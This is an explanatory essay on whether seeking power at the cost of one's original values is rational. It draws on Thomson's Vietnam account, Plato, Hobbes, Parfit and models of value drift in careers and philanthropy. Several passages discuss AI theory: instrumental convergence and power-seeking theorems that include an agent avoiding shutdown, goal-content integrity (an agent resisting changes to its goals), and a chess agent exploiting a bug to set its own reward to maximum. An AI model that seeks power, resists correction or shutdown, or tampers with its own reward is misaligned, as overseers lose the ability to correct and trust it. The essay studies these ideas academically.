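# Whether it is rational to gain power at the cost of one's own values

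## What the argument says

People and organisations often seek power because they want to do something with it. Philosophers since Plato have argued, in various versions, that such power is worthless to anyone who gives up the values they wanted it for while pursuing it. Critics mostly dispute how often this happens and whose values should decide whether it is a loss.

In a typical, undramatic case, a woman joins her country's foreign ministry because she thinks a war is wrong and wants to be somewhere she can say so. At first she is too junior for anyone to listen. Five years in, the minister listens to her, but objecting would lose her the next promotion, and she could object far more effectively from that higher post. After fifteen years she has risen a long way and has not yet objected to anything, because she keeps her post by staying silent.

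James C. Thomson, a former East Asia specialist at the US State Department and the White House under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described real officials in this position in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) and called it the "effectiveness" trap. On his account, an official's great asset was a reputation for being effective, and officials protected it by giving way on the issue at hand so that they could fight on a later one. Resigning looked worse than staying silent, because an official who stayed might still prevent a few bad things.

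### Terms and premises

A final value is something a person cares about for its own sake. Instrumental value is the worth a thing has only because it helps to get something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" is his word for final). Your sister has pneumonia, and you value her living at 1 and her dying at 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so these are also the expected values of giving it and withholding it. The penicillin has value only because it raises her chance of living. If you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, you would try hard to keep it from her, while caring about her as much as before.

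Power is the ability to bring about what one chooses, through money, office, technology or other people's cooperation. Influence is a weaker form of power in which others keep the final say, as when an adviser counsels a minister. A person's original values are the final values she held when she began to seek power, and an organisation's original values are defined in the same way. Value drift is a change in final values over time that the earlier self, or the organisation's founders, would not endorse. Many changes of mind are changes in belief rather than value drift. An official who opposed a war because of the deaths it would cause has drifted if she drops her objection because she no longer cares about those deaths, but not if diplomatic cables convince her that the war will save lives after all.

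The losses are easier to compare using the retained share, which is the fraction of someone's power that still serves their original values. A minister who uses a quarter of her authority to serve her original values and the rest to stay in office has a retained share of one quarter. If her power works against those values, the share is negative. Nobody can measure this precisely, but people who argue about whether a colleague has "sold out" are usually arguing about roughly this quantity.

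The argument then has three premises:

1. A person wants power as a means to her original values.
2. Getting power, or keeping it, can change what she will use it for.
3. Power that serves none of her original values is worth nothing by those values.

The argument implies that someone who expects to lose all her current values while gaining power has no reason, based on those values, to seek it. She will also lose at least years and friendships in the process, so she ends up worse off than if she had never sought power.

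Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since it only restates what instrumental value is. Premise 1 is false of some people. John Stuart Mill thought that many people come to want power, like money, for its own sake, and someone who wanted it that way from the start loses nothing when it stops being useful. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, a claim about how people and institutions behave. Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is a strong version of it. The premise itself uses only the word "can", and knowing that something can happen is not enough to tell whether to expect it.

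The conclusion is also narrower than it seems, because power is rarely worth exactly nothing once all of someone's original values are counted. The official's salary pays for her children's school, and she cared about her children before she cared about the war. Her post can still lose all of the extra worth that made her want it over an easier one. If it loses only some of that worth, the argument alone doesn't establish whether the trade was rational. That depends on how much power she gained and how much of her purpose she lost.

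### Three ways to lose the use of power

A person's power can stop serving her values because she cannot use it, no longer wants to, or uses it against those values. Thomson's description of Washington includes examples of each, some clearer than others.

The silent officials still thought the war was a mistake, but they could act on that belief only by using up the reputation that made their opinion count. George Ball, an Undersecretary of State, did speak. His colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate and from time to time invited him to argue against escalation. Thomson assumes Ball felt that he had fought for the right side, while the others felt that they had given it a full hearing, and the escalation went on. Thomson allows that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left before the autumn of 1966, when he did leave. So Ball may have kept a little influence,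 but we can't know how the war would have gone without him.

Someone who has stopped wanting to use her power is harder to catch, because from outside she looks just like someone waiting for the right moment. Thomson comes closest to describing this in his remark about the most senior men, rich, famous and secure in their place in history, who kept silent for fear of losing their connection with power. They had little left to gain by staying close to the president. Their silence suggests that they had come to want that closeness for its own sake, though some may sincerely have believed that they were still doing good by staying.

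The doubters who worked on public relations are a clearer case. Their superiors thought that people with doubts would be best at soothing the doubts of professors and clergymen. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, a critic of the war who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to prominent critics and receiving delegations of angry Quakers. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet titled *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title and lost. These men had stayed inside to restrain the war, but their knowledge and credibility went into defending it, so their retained share was negative.

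All of this is the recollection of one participant, who had his own reasons to explain why he stayed until 1966. It is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is. The pattern has no settled name in philosophy or political science. "Instrumental-value trap" is only a descriptive label for cases in which someone seeks power to serve her values, and then either the power can no longer serve them or she no longer tries to use it for them.

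### Plato's tyrants

The oldest well-known version of the argument is in Plato's *Gorgias*. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, admires orators because, like tyrants, they can kill whom they please, seize property, and drive people into exile. Socrates replies that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do what seems best to them but nothing that they want. Polus finds this claim monstrous, but Socrates then gets him to agree to it.

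Polus has already insisted that power is good for the person who has it. He also admits that a fool who does whatever he thinks best has no great power, since acting without sense is bad for the fool. Socrates next asks what people want when they do one thing for the sake of another. A patient who takes nasty medicine wants health. A merchant who goes to sea wants wealth, because nobody would choose the danger and trouble of the voyage for their own sake. Socrates concludes that a person who acts for an end wants the end, not the act.

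Socrates then sorts things into good, bad and neutral. Wisdom, health and wealth are good, their opposites are bad, and walking, sailing, wood and stones are neutral. People do neutral things for the sake of good ones, so a ruler who kills or banishes someone does it because he thinks it will do him good. If it does, he has done what he wanted, but if it harms him, he has done what seemed best to him and not what he wanted. Polus had said that power is good for its holder. By that standard, a ruler who harms himself this way does not have great power.

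Socrates goes too far in denying that the patient wants the medicine. The patient does want it, on condition that it works, just as someone might want penicillin for a sick sister. Yudkowsky complains that English uses the same verb for wanting something as a means and wanting it for its own sake, and Socrates takes advantage of a similar ambiguity. But his argument doesn't need that claim. If the tyrant wants the killing only on condition that it does him good, and it does him none, he has still failed to get what he was after.

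The bigger gap is that Socrates has shown only what follows if the killing is bad for the tyrant. Polus thinks it is usually very good for him, and says that Socrates would readily envy such a man. Socrates answers that one ought to pity him, and spends much of the rest of the dialogue defending the claim that injustice harms the person who commits it. A reader who rejects that claim can accept every earlier step and still think that most tyrants live fairly well.

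Two other differences matter for the three premises. First, Socrates builds benefit into the meaning of "power". If power is simply the ability to bring about what one chooses, the tyrant has a great deal of it, and Socrates has questioned only its worth. Second, Plato's tyrant is wrong about his own good from the outset, whereas the official in the foreign ministry was right about what she wanted the post for, and things went wrong later, as she got and kept it. Premise 2 includes this change over time, which Plato's argument lacks.

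The argument needs a sense of "wanting" in which a man can do exactly as he pleases and still fail to get what he wants. In *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, Brown and Shaw take this to be reflective, coherent desire, which is roughly what the tyrant would find he wanted if he thought it through and made his desires fit together. They are trying to meet two demands that are in tension. The desire has to belong to the tyrant from his own point of view, or it would not count as his. It also has to aim at something really good, or missing it would not matter.

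The word "rational" can carry either of the same two demands, that a choice serve the chooser's aims or that those aims be worth having. A man who wants only to be feared, and becomes feared, has chosen well by his own aims, though most people would call those aims rotten. The three premises concern only the first demand. That makes the argument less lofty than Plato's but much harder to dismiss, since it applies to a gangster who sought money to protect his brothers and lost them getting it. The distinction also matters for criticism of the silent official, whose critics tend to accuse her of bad values when she may only have misjudged when she would be free to speak.

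Others in antiquity put the thought more briefly. In the Gospel of Mark (8:36), Jesus asks what good it does a man to gain the whole world and lose his soul. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.5) that wealth cannot be the good people seek in life, because it is useful only as a means to something else.

### Hobbes, and power for any purpose

Thomas Hobbes thought that even a sensible person could not decide to stop seeking power. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only in death. Even a man content with moderate power, he says, may need more to be sure of keeping the means to live well that he already has. Hobbes also says that power grows as it proceeds, like fame, or like heavy bodies, which move faster the further they travel.

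Hobbes's argument partly supports the silent official. If rivals will take the post from anyone who stops defending it, she would lose the post and every later chance to speak by speaking early, so her patience is ordinary prudence. But the argument also explains why she never speaks. She planned to wait until her position was safe, and on Hobbes's account no position is ever safe. Someone who uses all her power to keep it has a retained share of zero, even if she has not changed her mind about anything.

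Hobbes also disagrees with the argument more fundamentally. He thinks happiness is a continual movement from one desire to the next, and that a man wants "to assure forever the way of his future desire", whatever that desire turns out to be. On this view, a person who went into politics to stop a war, and finds after ten years that he would rather build palaces, has not lost out, because his office lets him build them. Premise 3 measures power against the values a person started with. Hobbes gives those values no special standing, so anyone who agrees with him will accept premise 3 but consider it irrelevant.

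The idea that power is good for nearly any purpose appears in the philosophy of AI as instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of it in 2012, arguing that certain instrumental values raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this conflates two claims, that something would help an agent achieve many goals and that the agent is likely to pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent has several goals, and a means that is excellent for one can do too much harm to the others.

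How useful power is also depends on what counts as power. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing 2023) distinguishes control over resources that matter to people from being well placed to reach one particular goal whatever happens. In the paper's example of being well placed, a traveller who can pay for a taxi if the bus breaks down is better placed to reach the airport than one who can't. A person can easily have one kind of power without the other. Money is not much use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. The US president controls more resources than anyone, but the job would seriously hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. A mathematician would cross the street for ten million dollars but might well refuse to spend half her life earning it. In these terms, a person in the instrumental-value trap gains control over resources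 while becoming worse placed to reach the goal she wanted them for.

There are also theorems. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who wrote about artificial agents moving between a finite number of states. Each state s carries a reward R(s). V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can collect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state is then

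$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\,[\,V^*(s) - R(s)\,]$$

where E is an average over uncertainty about what the rewards are. Subtracting R(s) leaves out what the agent gets merely for being where it is, and the fraction in front stops the sum from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the paths open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the paths open from another. Turner and colleagues prove that the roomier state then has at least as much power on "most" reward functions, meaning that if one shuffles the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the roomier state as favour the other. In their example an agent can enter a room with several onward moves, enter a room with slightly fewer, or shut down for good. Most shuffles favour the rooms over shutting down.

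Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem concerns keeping options open, which is very different from the drive to take power at everyone else's expense that people who worry about AI need to establish. Second, the result is fragile. If we replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, the theorem favours entering that network. Replying that a clever agent would see that these states are all alike means giving up on counting options as a guide to what agents will do. Third, we learn little about anyone's actual values by shuffling them. Thorstad rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more ways to be a villain, but none of this makes it likely that he could easily have become one.

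The objection about sheep also applies to careers. A high office gives a person many options, but they don't help her if none of them lets her achieve what she took the office for.

The theorem has a more important limitation when applied to the trade of values against power. Turner and colleagues calculate the worth of a position by assuming that the agent will make the best possible use of it to pursue the same rewards as before. This means assuming a retained share of one, since neither gaining the position nor holding it changes what the agent wants. Premise 2 is that people often cannot assume this, so even if the whole theorem is granted, it is no evidence against the argument.

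Thorstad does not dispute the modest version of the claim, that money and position help with a great many goals and that a person who can have them without giving up much should usually take them. But other things are also useful for many goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow on what agents will tend to pursue if one assumes very little about their goals. Gallow lists keeping one's options open, leaving less of the future to chance, and preserving one's current goals. A person who lets her values go in order to gain power is therefore giving up something that is itself useful for almost any goal she might have.

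## When trading values for power pays

A person who gives up some of her values to gain power can still be better off if she gains enough power and keeps enough of her values. We can work out how much is enough with simple arithmetic.

### The break-even point

Let P be someone's power, counted in multiples of the power she started with, and let S be her retained share. She may also do harm, by her original values, on the way to getting power. Call that harm H, in the same units. The worth of her position is then

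$$W = P \times S - H$$

Before she starts, P and S are both 1 and H is 0, so W is 1. The trade pays if W ends up above 1, which happens when

$$S > \frac{1 + H}{P}$$

An official who doubles her power without doing any harm must keep more than half of it for her original purposes to come out ahead. If she multiplies it by ten, she needs to keep only more than a tenth. If she does harm to get the power, she must keep a larger share. Suppose she rises by writing speeches for a war she opposes, and the speeches set her cause back by as much as her junior post could have advanced it. H is then 1, and if her power doubles, she must keep all of it for her original purposes just to break even. She also does the harm before she knows whether she will be promoted, so if someone else gets the job, she has set her cause back without gaining any power.

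A small trade that does no harm is worthwhile when it increases power by a larger percentage than it reduces the retained share. The same loss of share therefore matters more in late compromises than in early ones. Giving up five percentage points reduces a person's worth by 5% when her share is 1, but by half when her share is 0.1.

Nathan Young's blog post *Don't go bankrupt, don't go rogue* compares several possible changes in his power and values. In one, he gains a little power and can use nearly all of his power for his current goals. In another, his goals shift somewhat, but he becomes so powerful that perhaps four times his present power still goes to his current goals. Both changes serve those goals better than staying as he is. In a third, he has less power and can use less of it for his old goals, so he advances them at about an eighth of the earlier pace.

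Position B, where he perhaps doubles his power but his goals change substantially, is harder to judge. At first he can't decide between A and B, but after putting numbers on the axes, he would rather stay where he is than move to B. By the break-even rule, he therefore expects less than half of the doubled power to serve his present goals. He adds that the new goals may be better, as when people have children and acquire new priorities.

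Position C gives him four times the power but a retained share of −25%, so it is worth −1. Staying put was worth 1, so the move is a loss of 2, as if his cause had lost one supporter as strong as he is now and gained an equally strong opponent. Young thinks C is plausibly worse than D, and on his figures it clearly is, although most people would call D a failed career and C a brilliant one. A further promotion that doubled his power again would lower C's worth from −1 to −2.

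If we leave H aside, W is zero only when S is exactly zero. Power with a small positive share is worth something, and enough of it is worth more than what the person had before. Power with a negative share is worse than having none. So the old claim that power is worthless to someone who has given up her values is true only if she has given up all of them and hasn't started working against them. People who argue about real careers disagree about the size of S.

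### How long to wait

Young's positions are snapshots. The official in the foreign ministry has to choose, year after year, between using the power she has and waiting until she has more. Suppose her power grows at a rate g, while her retained share decays at a rate λ, losing the same fraction of what remains each year. Starting from 1,

$$W(t) = e^{gt} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{(g-\lambda)t}$$

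Waiting is worthwhile as long as g exceeds λ. If g is 0.20 and λ is 0.05, her position after ten years is worth about 4.5 times what it was at the start, even though she has lost two fifths of her original purpose.

But if g exceeds λ every year, then by this formula waiting another year is always better, and a person who follows it will end her career without ever using her power. She needs some reason to stop waiting, such as a retirement date, slower growth, or an opportunity that won't come again.

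Exponential decay is also rather kind to her, because the share never reaches zero. If the share falls in a straight line instead, by a fixed amount d each year, it can pass through zero and become negative:

$$W(t) = e^{gt}(1 - dt)$$

The slope of this curve is $e^{gt}\,[\,g(1-dt) - d\,]$, which is zero when the retained share, 1 − dt, has fallen to d/g. The best moment to act is therefore

$$t = \frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{g}$$

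If d is larger than g, this date has already passed and she should act at once. If instead g = 0.20 and d = 0.05, her power grows fast and she loses a twentieth of her original purpose every year. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for officials.

| Year | Power | Retained share | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
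| 15 | 20.1 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 54.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 148.4 | −0.25 | −37.1 |

Judged by her original values, her patience is wise for fifteen years. Over the next five, she loses everything she had gained, and in the five after that she does far more harm than any good she could ever have done.

The largest losses come last because she loses five points of share every year while her power grows. The points she loses each year are worth about 0.05 units at the start and about 2.7 around year 20. Before year 20, growth in her power makes up for some of this loss, since part of the new power still serves her values. After year 20, growth adds to the loss. She changes at the same rate throughout, so she may well not notice anything unusual.

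The table assumes that she saves her power for one occasion. If she uses it every year instead, we can add up the results, where one unit is what her starting power achieves in a year. By year 20 she has done about 62 units of good. Over the next five years she does enough harm to bring her total down to about −6.

The best moment is also easy to miss, and acting too late does much more harm than acting too early. Someone who thinks her share falls by 0.04 a year will plan to act in year 20. If the true figure is 0.05, she will arrive with 55 times her original power and no wish to use any of it as she intended. If she instead thinks the figure is 0.06, she will act shortly before year 12, when her position is worth 4.3 rather than the best possible 5.0. A person who is unsure how fast she is changing should therefore act earlier than she would if she were certain of her best guess.

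### Drift rates in philanthropy

Donors face a version of this choice that is easier to put into numbers. They can give money away now, or invest it and give more later. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued for waiting, known as patient philanthropy, in a podcast interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020). At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $125,000 in a century and $17 million in two. Later donors will also know more. Two hundred years ago, for example, anti-malarial bed nets did not exist. But over that time the trustees may drift from the founder's goals and run the fund for themselves.

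Trammell very tentatively put this risk at about half a percent a year. He based the estimate on a cursory look at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years, and it applies to those that set out to last and had fairly well defined values. It also includes the risk that someone seizes the money, so the rate for value drift alone should be lower. At half a percent a year, about $76,000 of the $125,000 would on average still serve the donor's purposes after a century.

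Individuals seem to do much worse. Surveys from 2014 to 2018 of effective altruists, who try to use their money and careers to do the most good, suggest that about 60% were still involved after four or five years, a loss of 10 to 12% a year. This is a rough guide at best, because some of those who disappeared from the surveys may have kept giving. But if the loss is about 10% a year, a person who invests $1,000 at 5% for ten years will have about $1,630 and can expect only about $570 of it to go where she originally wanted. She should give now, or hand the money to an institution whose values change more slowly than hers.

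Unlike the official's shrinking share, these rates are the chance that a fund or a person is lost altogether in a given year, and e^(−λt) is the chance that they are still faithful after t years. The average is the same in both cases. The calculation counts lost money as worth nothing, which may be too optimistic. If money that had drifted did a quarter as much harm to the donor's aims as faithful money does good, as in Young's position C, the fund's expected worth would reach zero once its chance of being faithful had fallen to one in five. That would take about 16 years at a drift rate of 10% and about 320 years at 0.5%, however fast the money grows.

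The formula for the best rate of spending also shows what was wrong with the advice to wait for ever. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard result about someone living off a fixed fund. In slightly different notation, the fraction of the fund to spend each year is

$$\alpha = \frac{r\eta - r + \delta}{\eta}$$

Here r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future, which can include a constant yearly risk of drift. η measures how quickly extra spending within a year loses its value. If η is 1, the formula reduces to α = δ. Then, whatever the interest rate, a fund with a drift risk of 0.5% and no other reason to hurry should spend 0.5% of its money each year, and a person with a drift risk of 10% should spend 10%. If η is close to zero, so that the last dollar does nearly as much good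 as the first, and r is higher than δ, then α is negative and no best schedule exists, because it is always better to wait a bit longer. Diminishing returns solve this problem by giving even a patient donor a reason to spend something every year.

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, partly because other donors are less patient. In the simplest version of the 2021 model, impatient donors provide all the funding early on, and patient donors provide all of it later.

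Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, built a model much like P × S for its *Investing to give report* (2020). Its example is a hypothetical member called Mary, who has $1 million and wants to do as much long-term good as she can. She can give now, or invest in a stock index fund for ten years and then give. The model multiplies her financial returns, the extent to which the money still goes to the best causes that can be found (called persistence), and the change over ten years in how much good a dollar can do. In the model, waiting has a 70% chance of doing more good than giving now, and on average it does nine times as much. The 90% interval for that ratio runs from 0.1 to almost 40.

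Persistence had the least influence of the three. Most of the ninefold average comes from learning, which W = P × S leaves out. Many, but not all, of the experts in the organisation's survey thought there was a real chance that ten years of research would reveal opportunities more than ten times as good. Waiting looks less attractive where researchers have already learned more. For a donor who wants to help people alive today, the average ratio is 2.1 and waiting is better only half the time. An official also learns things, such as which memos the minister reads, and this can justify waiting even if her power isn't growing.

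Founders Pledge considers drift a minor problem because a well-designed fund can prevent most of it, for example by being legally required to pay out to charity. An earlier plan, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (2020), proposed fixing the fund's objective in law, choosing trustees who would guard it, and leaving room for new moral insights. Its initial suggestion for the objective was to provide the greatest benefit to all sentient beings, whenever and wherever they live. This would stop a trustee from spending the money on personal luxuries, but it would do much less to stop one who sincerely thought an opera house was what sentient beings needed most.

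Money can at least sit in a trust for a long time. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, for the cities to spend 200 years after his death. In 1990 they received $5 million and $2.3 million, which went to charity as he had wanted. But we remember Franklin's gift partly because it lasted, so it may not be typical. And most power can't be stored this way. The official can't put her future judgement in trust, so she can't infer much about her own prospects from a low drift rate for endowments.

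Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in November 2021. *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) reports that the fund had grown to about £1.99 million and had made three small grants, totaling $6,600, mainly to build a track record. Three years is far too short to test whether the fund will keep its purpose. The update also reports that some donors were reconsidering the case for waiting, because experts now expected advanced AI sooner. Investors who think the decisive moment is close have less reason to let their money grow for a century.

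Billionaires who promise to give later often give less than they promised. Those who sign the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half of their wealth, in their lifetimes or in their wills. Of the 22 American signers who had died, only eight had done so, according to The NonProfit Times' *Nearly All Giving Pledge Dollars Go To Donors' Private Foundations*. Fortune (2025) reported that most signers' wealth was growing faster than they were giving it away. These figures don't measure value drift, since some of the 14 who fell short may still have meant to keep their promise when they died, and others may never have meant to.

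### Why not to bet everything

An average like Mary's can be high even when the chance of ending up with nothing is also high. Young begins with a casino that offers a coin flip where heads triples your stake and tails loses it. Each dollar you bet returns $1.50 on average, so if only the average mattered, you should bet everything every time. After ten rounds, your average wealth would be about 58 times what you started with. But you would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 59,049 times your original money, and otherwise you would have nothing.

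His answer is to bet only part of what you have, and he points readers to Kelly betting, the rule of staking whatever fraction makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If you stake a fraction f of your wealth on this coin, heads multiplies your wealth by 1 + 2f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. The long-run growth rate per round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+2f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-f)$$

which is highest at f = 1/4, when wealth grows by about 6% a round. At f = 1/2, heads doubles your money and tails halves it, so in the long run you get nowhere. If you stake more than half each time, you will almost certainly end up with next to nothing, although every single bet has a positive expected value.

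A career can be a series of such bets. Suppose each promotion doubles the official's power and carries a 10% risk that she stops caring about the goals she joined the ministry to pursue. After ten promotions, her position is worth 357 times as much on average, but the chance that she still cares is only 35%. Someone who looks only at the average should accept every promotion.

Losing all one's values is in one way worse than going bankrupt. A bankrupt gambler still wants money and may borrow some to start again, but a person who has lost her values usually doesn't want them back, so she won't try to recover them. She can also lose more than her stake. In the casino, tails leaves the gambler with nothing. If tails instead left a person with three times the power and a retained share of −25%, the average return on the bet would fall from 1.5 to about 1.1.

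If many people share a cause, it can survive one of them failing, so each can reasonably take bigger risks than she would if she were its only supporter. If ten idealists each have a 35% chance of reaching the top with their values intact, we would expect three or four to succeed. But this argument works only if their risks are largely independent, and people who work in the same building and want the same promotions tend to change in the same direction. Having many supporters also doesn't help if a single bet puts everything at stake. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried accepted a hypothetical bet of this kind, with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it.

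The comparison with a casino is loose, because a person can't stake a quarter of her values the way a gambler stakes a quarter of her chips. But she can choose which bets to take and how much of her life depends on them. Most of Young's suggestions concern these choices. He recommends turning down positions that would corrupt you, saying awkward but true things, being willing to upset powerful people, and not letting even a very important cause take over your life. All of these mean giving up some power. In the model, they are worth it when they slow the fall in S by more than they slow the growth of P.

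### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a person can add up everything she cares about on one scale, but many people have some values that they won't trade. A doctor who refuses to take part in torture would still refuse if she were convinced that H was smaller than P × S, so the formula can't guide her decision. It also reduces a person's other values to a single share. If an official keeps all of her concern for her children but loses all of her concern about the war, a share of one half would be wrong for both.

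P and S are also difficult to measure. Young notes that someone who can spend $1 billion without asking anyone may have more power than someone who needs a long approval process to spend $10 billion. S is even harder to estimate, because the person best placed to do it is the one whose values may have changed. By year 18 in the table, the official's retained share has fallen to a tenth, and she may have come to think that the other nine tenths are what she always cared about. The model also assumes that her earlier values are the right standard, which is far from obvious if she has learned something since.

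Finally, the model measures a person's power against what she had before, and leaves out who would hold it otherwise. Yarrow Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) gives the example of donating $10 billion to poor people now. If they put it in an index fund earning 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. A donor who waits can't count that growth as an advantage, since the recipients could have earned it themselves. She has to show that she or her trustees would use the money better than the recipients would. Likewise, an official who wants a promotion has to compare herself with the colleague who would otherwise get it.

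## Choosing for a later self with different values

The break-even formula uses the values an official held when she joined the ministry. A career that is a loss by those values can be a great success by the values she holds when she retires, and there is some reason to judge it by either set.

### The Russian nobleman

Some people try to bind their later selves to their present values. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise not to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that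 he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking is only his later self. She promises, but his ideals later fade and he asks her to release him.

Normally the middle-aged Russian could release his wife from her promise. Parfit says most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. A smoker who makes you promise never to give him cigarettes is an exception because his craving clouds his judgement, and so is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. But the Russian isn't addicted to anything, and after thinking it over, he would like to keep his land.

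His wife may still feel that giving in would betray the young man she married, and that her present husband has no right to release her from her promise. Parfit explains this feeling through the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological continuity, and the psychological links (memories, intentions carried out, lasting traits of character) can be strong or weak. Nations survive in the same way, so historians can divide English history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and later Englands. The wife may likewise divide her husband's life between two successive selves. She made her promise to the earlier self, who no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it, just as nobody can release you from a promise to a dead man to look after his children.

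On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact that holds completely or not at all, so the husband is still fully the same man. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes the wife's attitude more plausible.

The case shows that a person's earlier and later selves can have a real conflict of interest, and that the later self will win unless someone else speaks for the earlier one, who is no longer around. But on the Complex View, if the middle-aged husband is too different from the young man to release the wife from her promise, it is unclear what right the young man had to give away the older man's land. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. Greater difference between the two selves therefore gives the wife more reason to stay loyal to the young man, but also weakens his claim on the estates.

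The case also doesn't show that the young man was right about the land. In Parfit's 1973 version, he calls the older husband "his later self". In the version from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes, he asks his wife to regard her husband as "his corrupted later self". By adding "corrupted", he assumes that he will have got worse, but he may have changed his mind only because he learned something about farming.

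### The murder pill

Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the murder pill is the usual illustration of why an agent would protect its values. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. *Preference stability* explains why he refuses it. He knows what the pill does, so he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he thinks that would be bad. He would be quite content afterwards, but that contentment is part of what he now objects to, so it doesn't count in the pill's favour.

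The argument doesn't depend on Gandhi's values being good. An agent that cared only about making paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about something else, because fewer paperclips would result. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture on how advanced AI systems would behave, computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then use all the abilities it had acquired for its original goal to work against that goal, so its retained share, in the terms used for careers, would be negative.

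Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He calls this motive goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent will drop subgoals all the time as it learns. Bostrom considers the motive even more fundamental, in a sense, than survival. A program that can copy itself can lose one copy while the others keep pursuing its goals, but none will be left to pursue them if every copy's final goals change.

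People often don't behave like this. Bostrom says that we often seem happy to let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. Also, Gandhi knows what the pill would do to his values, but we rarely know how a choice, such as accepting a promotion to deputy director, will change ours.

### Three kinds of agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and can choose any utility function to have from the next step on. A utility function is a rule that gives everything that has happened so far a score between 0 and 1. Scores are multiplied by a factor γ, which is less than 1, for each step into the future.

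The agents differ in which scores they add up and in whose future choices they expect. Write h_k for everything that has happened up to step k, and u_t for the utility function the agent has at step t. The values they try to maximise are then

$$\text{hedonistic: } E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{ignorant: } E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

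$$\text{realistic: } E_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

E_same is an average calculated as if the agent will keep choosing as it does now, while E_changed is calculated using the choices it would make after changing itself.

| Agent | Values it judges the future by | Choices it expects | Attitude to changing its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Those it would make now | Wants to |
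| Ignorant | Those it has now | Those it would make now | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Those it has now | Those its changed self would make | Refuses any change that would do harm by its present values |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility function to 1 whatever happens. It then gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), without having to win another game. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent.

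The ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how they change the agent, so it may wreck itself by accident. An official is ignorant in this sense if she accepts every promotion, assuming that she will choose in the new office as she would today.

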